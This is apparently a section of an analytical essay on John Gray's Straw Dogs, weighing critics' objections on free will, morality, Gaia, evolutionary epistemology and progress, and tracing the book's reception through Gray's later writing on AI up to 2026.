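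Other researchers have questioned what the build-up is. Aaron Schurger and two colleagues proposed in 2012 that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when random drift in the brain's activity crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned at the moment of movement produces an upward slope, because every recording ends with a crossing. On this account, the start of the slope is not a decision the brain has already made. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared pointless choices with ones that determined which charity would receive $1,000. They found the usual readiness potential before the pointless choices and almost none before the ones that mattered.

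These experiments therefore give Gray much less support than they seemed to in 2002. He also draws on Joseph Conrad's Lord Jim, who abandons his ship and can only say that it seems he had jumped. This may be better evidence, since many people recognise the experience. Sutherland, who edited a journal of consciousness studies, thought Gray was with the sceptical majority on free will. But even if Gray is right about free will, that would do little to refute belief in progress, because people who never chose their own characters can still see a flood coming and build a wall.

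### Morality and the prisoner's cap

Gray separates ethics from morality. Ethics is the practice of virtues such as courage and wisdom, and he thinks it comes from our animal nature. Morality is a set of laws that everyone must obey, and he calls it "a sickness peculiar to humans". In Sutherland's summary, Socrates invented it, Christianity made it universal, and Kant and the American philosopher John Rawls carried it on in secular form. Gray prefers the Taoists, for whom living well is a skill, "the knack of knowing what to do". He told Hackworth that people who behave ethically usually do so from settled habit or strong sympathy.

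Gray retells a story from *The Cap*, a memoir by Roman Frister, to show how little moral laws matter. At sixteen, Frister was a prisoner in an Auschwitz labour camp. A senior prisoner raped him and then stole his cap to get him killed, because the guards shot anyone who came to roll call without one. Frister took the cap of a sleeping man. When he heard the man being shot the next morning, he was "delighted to be alive". Gray concludes that morality is a convenience for normal times.

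Sutherland replies that Kant would have taken our horror at the story as a sign of an innate moral nature. This reply isn't quite enough, because Gray can attribute the horror to sympathy, which he counts as animal. Gordon makes the more damaging objection that a moral rule tells people what they ought to do, so examples of people breaking it do not refute it. He points out that many societies have kept slaves, and that this is no argument for slavery. He thinks our revulsion at the camps is evidence for standards that go beyond local custom.

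Gray dismisses the gap between "is" and "ought" as a peculiarity of Western philosophy that would have baffled the Taoists of ancient China. But his own view needs a similar distinction. He writes that genocide is "as human as art or prayer", so telling people to live according to their nature does not rule it out, and even a slave trader can have the knack of knowing what to do.

Gray is more persuasive when he objects to treating one way of life as the model for everyone. On page 58 he asks whether samurai in Edo Japan and Mongol nomads were somehow lacking because they did not believe they shaped their own lives. Gordon agrees that they were not, but says this is a different issue, because people who live by custom can still be ends in themselves, whom nobody may torture or enslave. Since Gray too believes some things are bad for human beings anywhere, he is closer to Gordon than his talk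 of sickness suggests.

### Gaia and "Homo rapiens"

Gray denies that humans are special, and he uses James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis to present them as ordinary. The hypothesis treats the Earth as a self-regulating system. In this view, humans are one species among millions, and lately a harmful one. Lovelock described the planet as suffering from "a plague of people". Gray calls the species *Homo rapiens*, a pun on *Homo sapiens* from the Latin for seizing or plundering, and says it is "not obviously worth preserving".

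Gray also uses Gaia to forecast what will happen to the human population. He writes that the Earth can support nearly eight billion people only if they desolate it, and he quotes the writer Reg Morrison, who expected the population to collapse to between half a billion and one billion by 2150. Turner objects that Gray considers only these two extremes, even though birth rates tend to fall as people become more prosperous and women learn to read. The population passed eight billion in November 2022, and birth rates have continued to fall in most countries. Humans do damage other species, but neither of Gray's extremes is clearly the likely outcome.

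Gray says that his view of Gaia is "consistent with the narrowest scientific orthodoxy", and part of it is. Lovelock and Andrew Watson used a simple model, Daisyworld, to show that a planet could regulate itself without any purpose. Dark daisies absorb heat and spread when the sun is weak, which warms the planet. White daisies reflect heat and spread when the sun is strong, which cools it. But several Darwinian biologists, including Richard Dawkins, objected that natural selection works on organisms that compete and reproduce, and the Earth does neither. Gray relies on both Darwin and Gaia, so he needed to answer this objection. Instead he writes that critics call the theory unscientific because "they fear and hate it".

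This passage annoyed Shearmur more than anything else in the book. He complains that Gray doubts that science discovers truth, yet quotes its findings when they suit him and disregards scientific criticism when it doesn't. Shearmur wonders whether Gray has any grounds for accepting Gaia except that it matches his pessimism. Gordon found a similar case on page 24, where Gray says that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics contradicts classical logic by making the same event both happen and not happen. Gordon points out that there is no contradiction, because the two outcomes occur in different worlds.

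### Can an evolved mind trust Darwin?

Gray writes that "the human mind serves evolutionary success, not truth". Natural selection favours whatever helps animals to survive and reproduce, and that can include error. Someone who sincerely overrates himself may be better at attracting a mate. So Gray thinks that if Darwin was right, humans cannot learn the truth through science and become free.

But Darwin's theory came from a human mind. If such minds are unfit to find the truth, we have no reason to believe the theory, and Gray loses his reason for distrusting our minds. Kenan Malik (2002) made this objection in *Blank Slates and Straw Dogs* when the book appeared, arguing that if we are just another animal, we cannot trust the claim that we are. Tallis, more harshly, says that Gray has "sawn off the epistemic branch on which he was sitting", and asks how anyone whose life was a fragmentary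 dream could be awake enough to know it, let alone to know it of seven billion other people.

Darwin raised this worry long before Gray, in an 1881 letter describing his "horrid doubt" about whether convictions that had developed from the minds of lower animals were at all trustworthy. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga later used this doubt to argue for belief in God, who could have made sure that our minds were reliable. Gray is an atheist, so he cannot answer the doubt this way.

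Gray plainly has his own view of human nature, so it would not be enough for him to say that he was only borrowing his opponents' beliefs. On that defence, he was showing humanists, who accept the authority of science, that science undermines their humanism. The text gives this some support, since he introduces Darwin with the remark that science "has today an authority that common experience cannot rival".

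A better reply is to weaken the claim. Selection often produces true beliefs as a by-product, because a monkey that misjudges the distance to a branch is less likely to survive and reproduce. Our minds are least reliable on questions where mistakes do little harm or flatter us. On those questions people can do better with instruments, experiments and rivals who are keen to prove them wrong. Gray concedes something like this. Campbell quotes him on page 20 as saying that science can "now and then" break free of practical needs and serve the pursuit of truth, and he told Hackworth that he was neither a sceptic nor a relativist about science.

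This reply saves Gray from contradicting himself, but it seriously weakens his case against human uniqueness. If people can build institutions that correct the errors of their evolved minds about planets and diseases, they have escaped at least one limit on the lives of other animals. Courts, elections and a free press are attempts to do something similar in politics. They may work much less well than laboratories, and Gray could argue that they always will. But he would have to show this from history, because he could no longer say that Darwin's theory rules out such correction.

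### Technology without anyone in charge

Gray applies this argument to technology, which he calls "an event that has befallen the world" in a passage that Farnam Street quotes. He thinks humanity cannot learn to use its inventions wisely, as people say it must, because humanity is not an agent that can learn. There are only governments, companies, criminals and armies, each with its own purposes. He expects any re-engineering of the human species to result from their struggles with one another. He adds that weapons made from viruses would be hard to control even if there were fewer states, because designing them does not take enormous amounts of money or equipment.

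This is one of the better arguments in the book, and it doesn't depend on whether humans are animals, but it proves less than Gray wants. In the early 1970s Lovelock himself detected chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in fridges and spray cans, in the air over the Atlantic. Other scientists found that they could destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Separate states did this by treaty, without humanity acting as a single agent, and they had only a small number of manufacturers to regulate. Viruses, Gray's example, would be much harder to control because so many more people could make them.

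Gray sees the hope that technology will rescue humans from death as a secular form of salvation. His most striking example is the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), who wanted people to use science to bring all their ancestors back to life. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) explain in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* that Fedorov saw resurrection as a collective duty the living owed to the dead, whereas other Christians only hoped for it.

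Some Bolsheviks took up a secular version of the idea. HuffPost's *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?* describes the "God-builders", who expected science to give humans godlike powers. Two of them, the ministers Leonid Krasin and Anatoly Lunacharsky, sat on the commission that organised Lenin's funeral, and before the body was embalmed there was serious discussion of reviving it one day. In *Dear Google, please solve death*, Gray (2017) adds the cosmists, who hoped to reach immortality through space travel and whose 1920 manifesto carried the slogan "Dead of the world, unite!"

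Here Gray comes close to proving that a secular hope descended from a religious one, as Blumenberg demanded. He never does this for progress in general. Fedorov was an Orthodox believer, the God-builders drew on him, and both wanted the dead to rise. But very few humanists have wanted this, and hoping for progress such as better hospitals doesn't require expecting to live forever.

Gray does not think technology will save humans, but he isn't troubled that it might replace them. He says that we call our bodies natural and our machines artificial only because of "the accident of our origins". If machines replace us, it will be "an evolutionary shift no different from" the one in which bacteria combined to create our earliest ancestors. Biologists think that about two billion years ago one microbe took in another, whose descendants still supply our cells with energy as mitochondria. Both partners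 in that merger left descendants, so it is an odd comparison for a replacement. Even if Gray is right that the two events are no different in evolutionary terms, people, unlike bacteria, would have reasons to object to being replaced.

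## How the book was received and how its argument was used, 2002 to 2026

Novelists took to *Straw Dogs* before philosophers did. J. G. Ballard called it "powerful and brilliant" (quoted in Taylor 2007, *Liberal portions of blame*). The scientist James Lovelock and the theologian Don Cupitt also praised it before publication, though Lovelock was not a neutral judge, since the book relies on his Gaia hypothesis. Will Self sought Gray out for an interview and told readers of *The Independent* that the book contained no jargon. He suggested that a more populist title would have promised to teach people to contemplate the destruction of most of humanity "with Total Equanimity".

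Self admired the writing and called the arguments rigorous, but he valued the shock most. He compared the book to a bucket of cold water that drenched him even though he knew it was coming. Gray described his method as sculptural, chipping away at inherited philosophy to see what remained, but Self could see only the sculptor and a heap of broken ideas. Self was a father, and he had wanted to meet Gray mainly to ask whether he had children. Gray had none and doubted that having them would have changed his views. He said future generations would "have their day in the sun" like everyone else. Frederic Raphael, also a novelist, was much less impressed.

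*Straw Dogs* reached the top five of the Sunday Times bestseller list, and the novelist Monica Ali chose it as her book of the year, according to the publisher's description of Horton and Newey's *The Political Theory of John Gray*, a later collection of essays. An unsourced list that circulates online also includes choices of the book by the novelist Jim Crace, in *The Times*, and the journalist Jason Cowley, in the *New Statesman*. The list is not reliable, because *Books of the Year* (Cowley, 2007), a collection of Cowley's choices for that magazine, gives novels by Milan Kundera and Michel Houellebecq for 2002.

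Malcolm Bull, reviewing Gray's later book *Black Mass* in the London Review of Books, thinks the timing of *Straw Dogs* helped its reception. It came out a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Bull says it expressed "a despair that people had not known they felt". He finds the despair odd, because the Cold War had threatened far worse. Gray preferred to think that readers had a taste for a humbler view of themselves. Both explanations may be true, but they don't bear on whether Gray's argument was right.

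### The academics catch up

Gray told Hackworth that he knew of no reviews in academic journals, but this was soon out of date. In 2006 the *Critical Review of International Social and Political Philosophy* devoted an issue to his work, which Horton and Newey then turned into their book. The catalogue of the National Library of the Netherlands (2006) lists eleven essays, an introduction and a reply by Gray. Many contributors were more interested in his pluralism and his quarrel with liberalism, but several took on *Straw Dogs*.

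In *Is John Gray a Nihilist?*, the American political theorist George Kateb (2006) concluded that Gray was not a nihilist, meaning someone who wants nothingness in place of what exists, because Gray wants the rest of nature to flourish. But Kateb thought that Gray contemplated the end of the human race, or its reduction to a small fraction of its numbers, with calm "and even some pleasure". He judged the book a mixed success at deflating human pride and a complete success as a provocation. He thought it might leave some readers with "a chastened humanism", which was not what Gray intended.

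In *Gray's Elegy for Progress*, Morgan (2006) denied that history had refuted the liberal idea of progress. Some liberals tie their hopes to particular historical conditions, and Gray can point out that conditions change. Others measure societies by how close they come to an ideal of the independent individual. They can say that a society has moved closer or further away without claiming that history tends toward the ideal. Gray, as a pluralist, would object to measuring every society against one ideal, but that is a disagreement about values, which historical events can't settle.

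Gray (2006), in *Reply to Critics*, rejected the charge of nihilism and said that political theorists should try to frame "a true view of humans and their circumstances". This is much more ambitious than his earlier suggestion to Hackworth that readers take as much or as little of the book as they liked. If Gray is offering a true view, his critics are entitled to test it.

### Does Gray leave any reason to act?

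The most serious political criticism came from Danny Postel, who called the book "a program for complete political passivity" in The Nation. Gray blames the destruction of nature on the human species and explicitly clears capitalism, industry and every other human institution. Postel wrote that this was welcome news for the people who run polluting companies and terrible news for anyone trying to restrain them. If Gray is right, he argued, there is no point in alternative energy or in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases.

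Postel is right about the species, because a trait that all humans share cannot explain why the average American emits several times as much carbon dioxide as the average Indian. Wealth, fuel and law explain most of that difference, and governments can change at least the last two. Postel adds that environmentalists had already had this argument. The newsletter of Earth First!, an American direct-action group, once ran an article celebrating AIDS as nature's punishment of humanity. The social theorist Murray Bookchin attacked such views, and the group's founder, Dave Foreman, later repudiated much of its misanthropy. Barry (2006), in *Straw Dogs, Blind Horses and Post-Humanism*, is friendlier to Gray but makes a similar criticism. He calls Gray an ecological thinker but not a Green one, because Gray embraces Lovelock's science without engaging with what Greens say about society and politics.

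Postel also compares *Straw Dogs* with its short sequel, *Al Qaeda and What It Means to Be Modern* (2003). In the sequel, Gray argues that al-Qaeda is a modern organisation, with a structure like a drug cartel's and an idea of the revolutionary vanguard taken from the Bolsheviks. He ends by advising people to rethink how regimes that will always differ can "coexist in peace". Postel asks why anyone should bother if, as Gray wrote in *Straw Dogs*, lovers of the Earth should look forward to a time "when humans have ceased to matter".

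Gray answered this kind of criticism in interviews. He told Hackworth that politics is "a matter of juggling necessary evils", and that people should hope only for skilful ways to handle recurring evils such as war. He told Self that in his journalism he asked how to manage each problem with the least damage. He also denied that his view of humanity should make anyone give up. He said that people who collapse in despair over the species must think they were responsible for it, which he called "a sort of dilute Christian view". Some psychotherapists who contacted him had found it liberating to drop false hopes. His critics reminded him of the Victorian Christians who warned that people without faith would turn to drink, rape and suicide, although social order did not collapse when many people lost their faith.

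The Victorian comparison answers part of Postel's charge. People can work for a ceasefire without any theory of history, and Gray has a reason to want one, since he thinks some things are bad for everybody. By 2013 he also had views on energy policy. He told the musician Nick Talbot that he could not join the Greens because they disdained technical fixes such as nuclear power, which he thought would help people adapt to a changing climate. "The human animal will muddle through", he said in Talbot's *Myth Congeniality*, a much less bleak forecast than the collapse in population he had predicted in 2002.

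But Gray's reasons for acting come from his earlier pluralism and have little basis in *Straw Dogs*, where he often writes from the planet's point of view, from which a massacre and a peace treaty hardly differ. As Newey (2006) observes in *Gray's Blues*, Gray's pessimism keeps driving him away from politics, but he cannot stay away. Gray's answers also don't address Postel's point about industry, because someone who manages evils still has to know which people and institutions are causing them.

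Gray also concedes more than he seems to notice. If some ways of managing an evil are more skilful than others, people can get better at it. He told Hackworth that the advocates of the Iraq war might have thought twice if they had studied the trouble the British had there in the 1920s. He was asking politicians to use a lesson some eighty years old, which they could do only if political knowledge can survive from one generation to another.

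### *Black Mass* and the war in Iraq

Iraq became the central case in Gray's *Black Mass: Apocalyptic Religion and the Death of Utopia* (2007). In *Straw Dogs* he had traced belief in progress to the Christian hope of salvation. He now traced whole political movements to Christian apocalypticism, the expectation that the present world will soon end and a perfect one begin. These movements ranged from the Anabaptists who seized the German city of Münster in 1534 to the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks, the Nazis and the American neoconservatives. As King summarises the argument in *Prophet of gloom*, the neoconservatives kept a utopian habit of mind when they moved from left to right, and this combined with George W. Bush's evangelical religion and the confidence of liberal interventionists to produce the invasion.

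Laurie Taylor, the humanist who had interviewed Gray about *Straw Dogs*, found the chapters on the War on Terror "utterly persuasive" but was much less happy with the theory around them. He agreed that some Enlightenment thinkers had hopelessly optimistic ideas, but argued that the people who helped bring down Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were often the ones who believed most strongly in the Enlightenment's freedoms. He thought it mocked the dead to suggest that the two sides were related.

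The Iraq war is strong evidence that an army cannot count on installing democracy in a country whose history its leaders have neglected. It is weaker evidence that the idea of installing democracy by force came from Christianity, because the planners' ignorance of Iraq would have done the same harm wherever the idea came from. The war also does not show that armies can never install democracy, since West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies after Allied occupation. Both countries had some earlier experience of parliaments, which supports Gray's advice to study history but not his larger claim about progress.

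Taylor was also annoyed that Gray had ignored the objections to *Straw Dogs*. He recalled telling Gray that he and his friends were piecemeal reformers, and that he had searched his own beliefs for a hidden utopia and found none. Gray answered that there were two types of liberal humanist. Some held shallow, conventional beliefs and seemed almost relieved when he voiced their doubts. The others were so heavily armoured that they never suspected their beliefs might be myths. Taylor saw that this left him no way to disagree, because Gray would take any denial as a sign that he belonged to the second type.

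Gray was still making this argument in 2013. He told Talbot that Chinese, Indian, Japanese and Russian audiences understood him at once. People in Britain and America did not, he said, because they had seen two or three generations of gradual improvement and could not imagine suddenly losing it. That may explain why they believe in progress, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

Bull, in the London Review of Books, attacked the logic of Gray's theory of history. Gray calls history "recurring gain and loss", without overall progress or decline. Taken strictly, this means gains and losses are always equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Gray could know this only by adding up benefits across all of humanity, which he says no one can do. Bull's example of a lasting gain is the rule that all drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road.

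Gray could reply to the first point that he means only that each gain is temporary, not that gains and losses cancel out. The second point is a real counterexample, but a convenient one, because the rule needs little enforcing when drivers who cross to the other side are likely to crash. An official, however, may hope to benefit from breaking a ban on torture, and Gray is mostly concerned with gains of that kind.

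Bull's most interesting suggestion is that Gray still thinks in Cold War terms. In Bull's view, Gray assumes that progress required the whole world to adopt either communism or American-style capitalism, and treats the failure of both as the failure of progress. But in *Enlightenment's Wake* (1995), Gray had wanted Western countries to give up such projects and share the earth with very different cultures. If they did, the world would improve by his own standards.

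### *The Silence of Animals*

Gray returned to the themes of *Straw Dogs* in *The Silence of Animals* (2013), a quieter book composed largely of other people's writing. Bari (2013), in her review *The Silence of Animals*, says she once threw *Straw Dogs* across a room and chipped a china swan, but found Gray gentler in the new book. Gray recommends "godless mysticism", by which he means watching the non-human world so closely that one forgets oneself, without expecting to meet a God. His model is J. A. Baker, whose *The Peregrine* (1967) describes a year spent following falcons. This develops the question at the end of *Straw Dogs* about whether the aim of life could be simply to see.

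Neither Bari nor King thought Gray had left the human world behind. Bari found that Gray took so much pleasure in novels and poems that the book "lacks the conviction of its despair". King noticed that Baker writes as if he were one of the falcons ("We shun men"). Since a falcon has no opinion of men, King concluded that Baker was using the bird to express his own dislike of them, and he suspected Gray of doing the same.

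King's main criticism is that Gray had begun to blur his distinction between progress in science and progress in ethics and politics. He quotes Gray as saying that science has become "a channel for myths" and, twenty pages later, that science and myth are both "makeshifts that humans erect as shelters from a world they cannot know". If science is only another shelter, it is hard to see why it should progress when ethics and politics do not.

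Gray had an answer that King does not consider. He told Talbot that he leaned towards instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting and controlling events and need not describe what lies behind them. A tool can improve without being a true picture of anything, so science can be a makeshift and still advance. This preserves the distinction but creates another problem. If science can improve without special access to the truth, so can politics, and people could in principle improve their institutions as they improve their instruments. King makes a similar point in response to Gray's claim that science has shown humans not to be rational animals, replying that they are "rational enough to have science".

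King also objects to Gray's use of a scene from the travel writer Norman Lewis. In Naples, just after the city's wartime liberation, a group of blind, weeping girls appeared at the door of a restaurant, and none of the diners stopped eating. Gray uses the scene to show what people are like. But Lewis wrote that he would never recover from the memory, and King asks why he wouldn't, if fellow feeling is a myth. Lewis was as human as the diners, and much of politics is trying to get people to behave more like him, or feeding the girls whether or not the diners care.

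In the same year Gray told Talbot that "every secular humanist actually believes" that civilisation advances with knowledge despite many setbacks, and that its gains are normally cumulative and potentially irreversible. But Taylor had written in 2007 that few humanists would deny that progress could be reversed. Gray himself held the ancient view that advances in ethics and politics are "real and worth fighting for" but always disappear within a few generations.

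That phrase gives his claim a rough time limit, which makes it easier to test. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, about seven generations ago, and has not restored it. This case shows that some gains outlast a few generations, though it does not prove that this one is permanent. To keep his claim, Gray would have to allow a much longer period, which he could do.

By this time even sympathetic reviewers were tiring of the pattern. *The Gray Zone*, in The Nation, found Gray almost always worth reading, but complained that he simplified his opponents and that his constant pessimism had become a teleology of its own. The Arts Fuse's *Book Review* of *The New Leviathans* (2023) went much further and compared him to Oswald Spengler, the German prophet of Western decline whose pessimism, it says, helped fascism to grow. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because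 Spengler thought civilisations followed a fixed course, whereas Gray thinks history has no course at all.

### From *Straw Dogs* to artificial intelligence

Gray has since applied his argument to artificial intelligence. In *The human era is ending*, a 2023 *New Statesman* essay, he sees no chance of a pause in AI development, because there is no such agent as humanity to order one, only rival companies and states and people with conflicting purposes. He calls the idea of a single godlike machine mind "a relic of monotheism" and thinks something like Homer's warring gods is more likely. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (April 2026), he reviewed Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis and a colleague had proposed using machine intelligence to solve social problems too complex for human brains.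 Gray replies that many such problems are conflicts of values, such as whether assisted dying makes a society better, and that greater intelligence cannot resolve them. He could have written most of this in 2002, and it has the same weakness as his earlier argument, since rival states can sometimes agree on limits without becoming a single agent.

Gray has changed his mind about what people stand to lose from AI. In *Straw Dogs* he treated the replacement of humans by machines as one more evolutionary shift. In 2023 he feared that even if people survived, they would give up difficult friendships and chance meetings for artificial companions, and with them "the definitively human experience of living as a fleshly, mortal creature". By 2026 he was also predicting mass poverty among lawyers, translators and accountants. He praised Hassabis for refusing to sign an open letter calling for a pause,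 and wrote that the question now is "whether we can learn how to coexist" with AI. Gray denies that humanity is a collective agent, but this "we" could mean separate societies. In 2023 he had suggested that some might opt out of the technology and others might learn to use it mainly for good purposes, which is close to what a meliorist would hope for.
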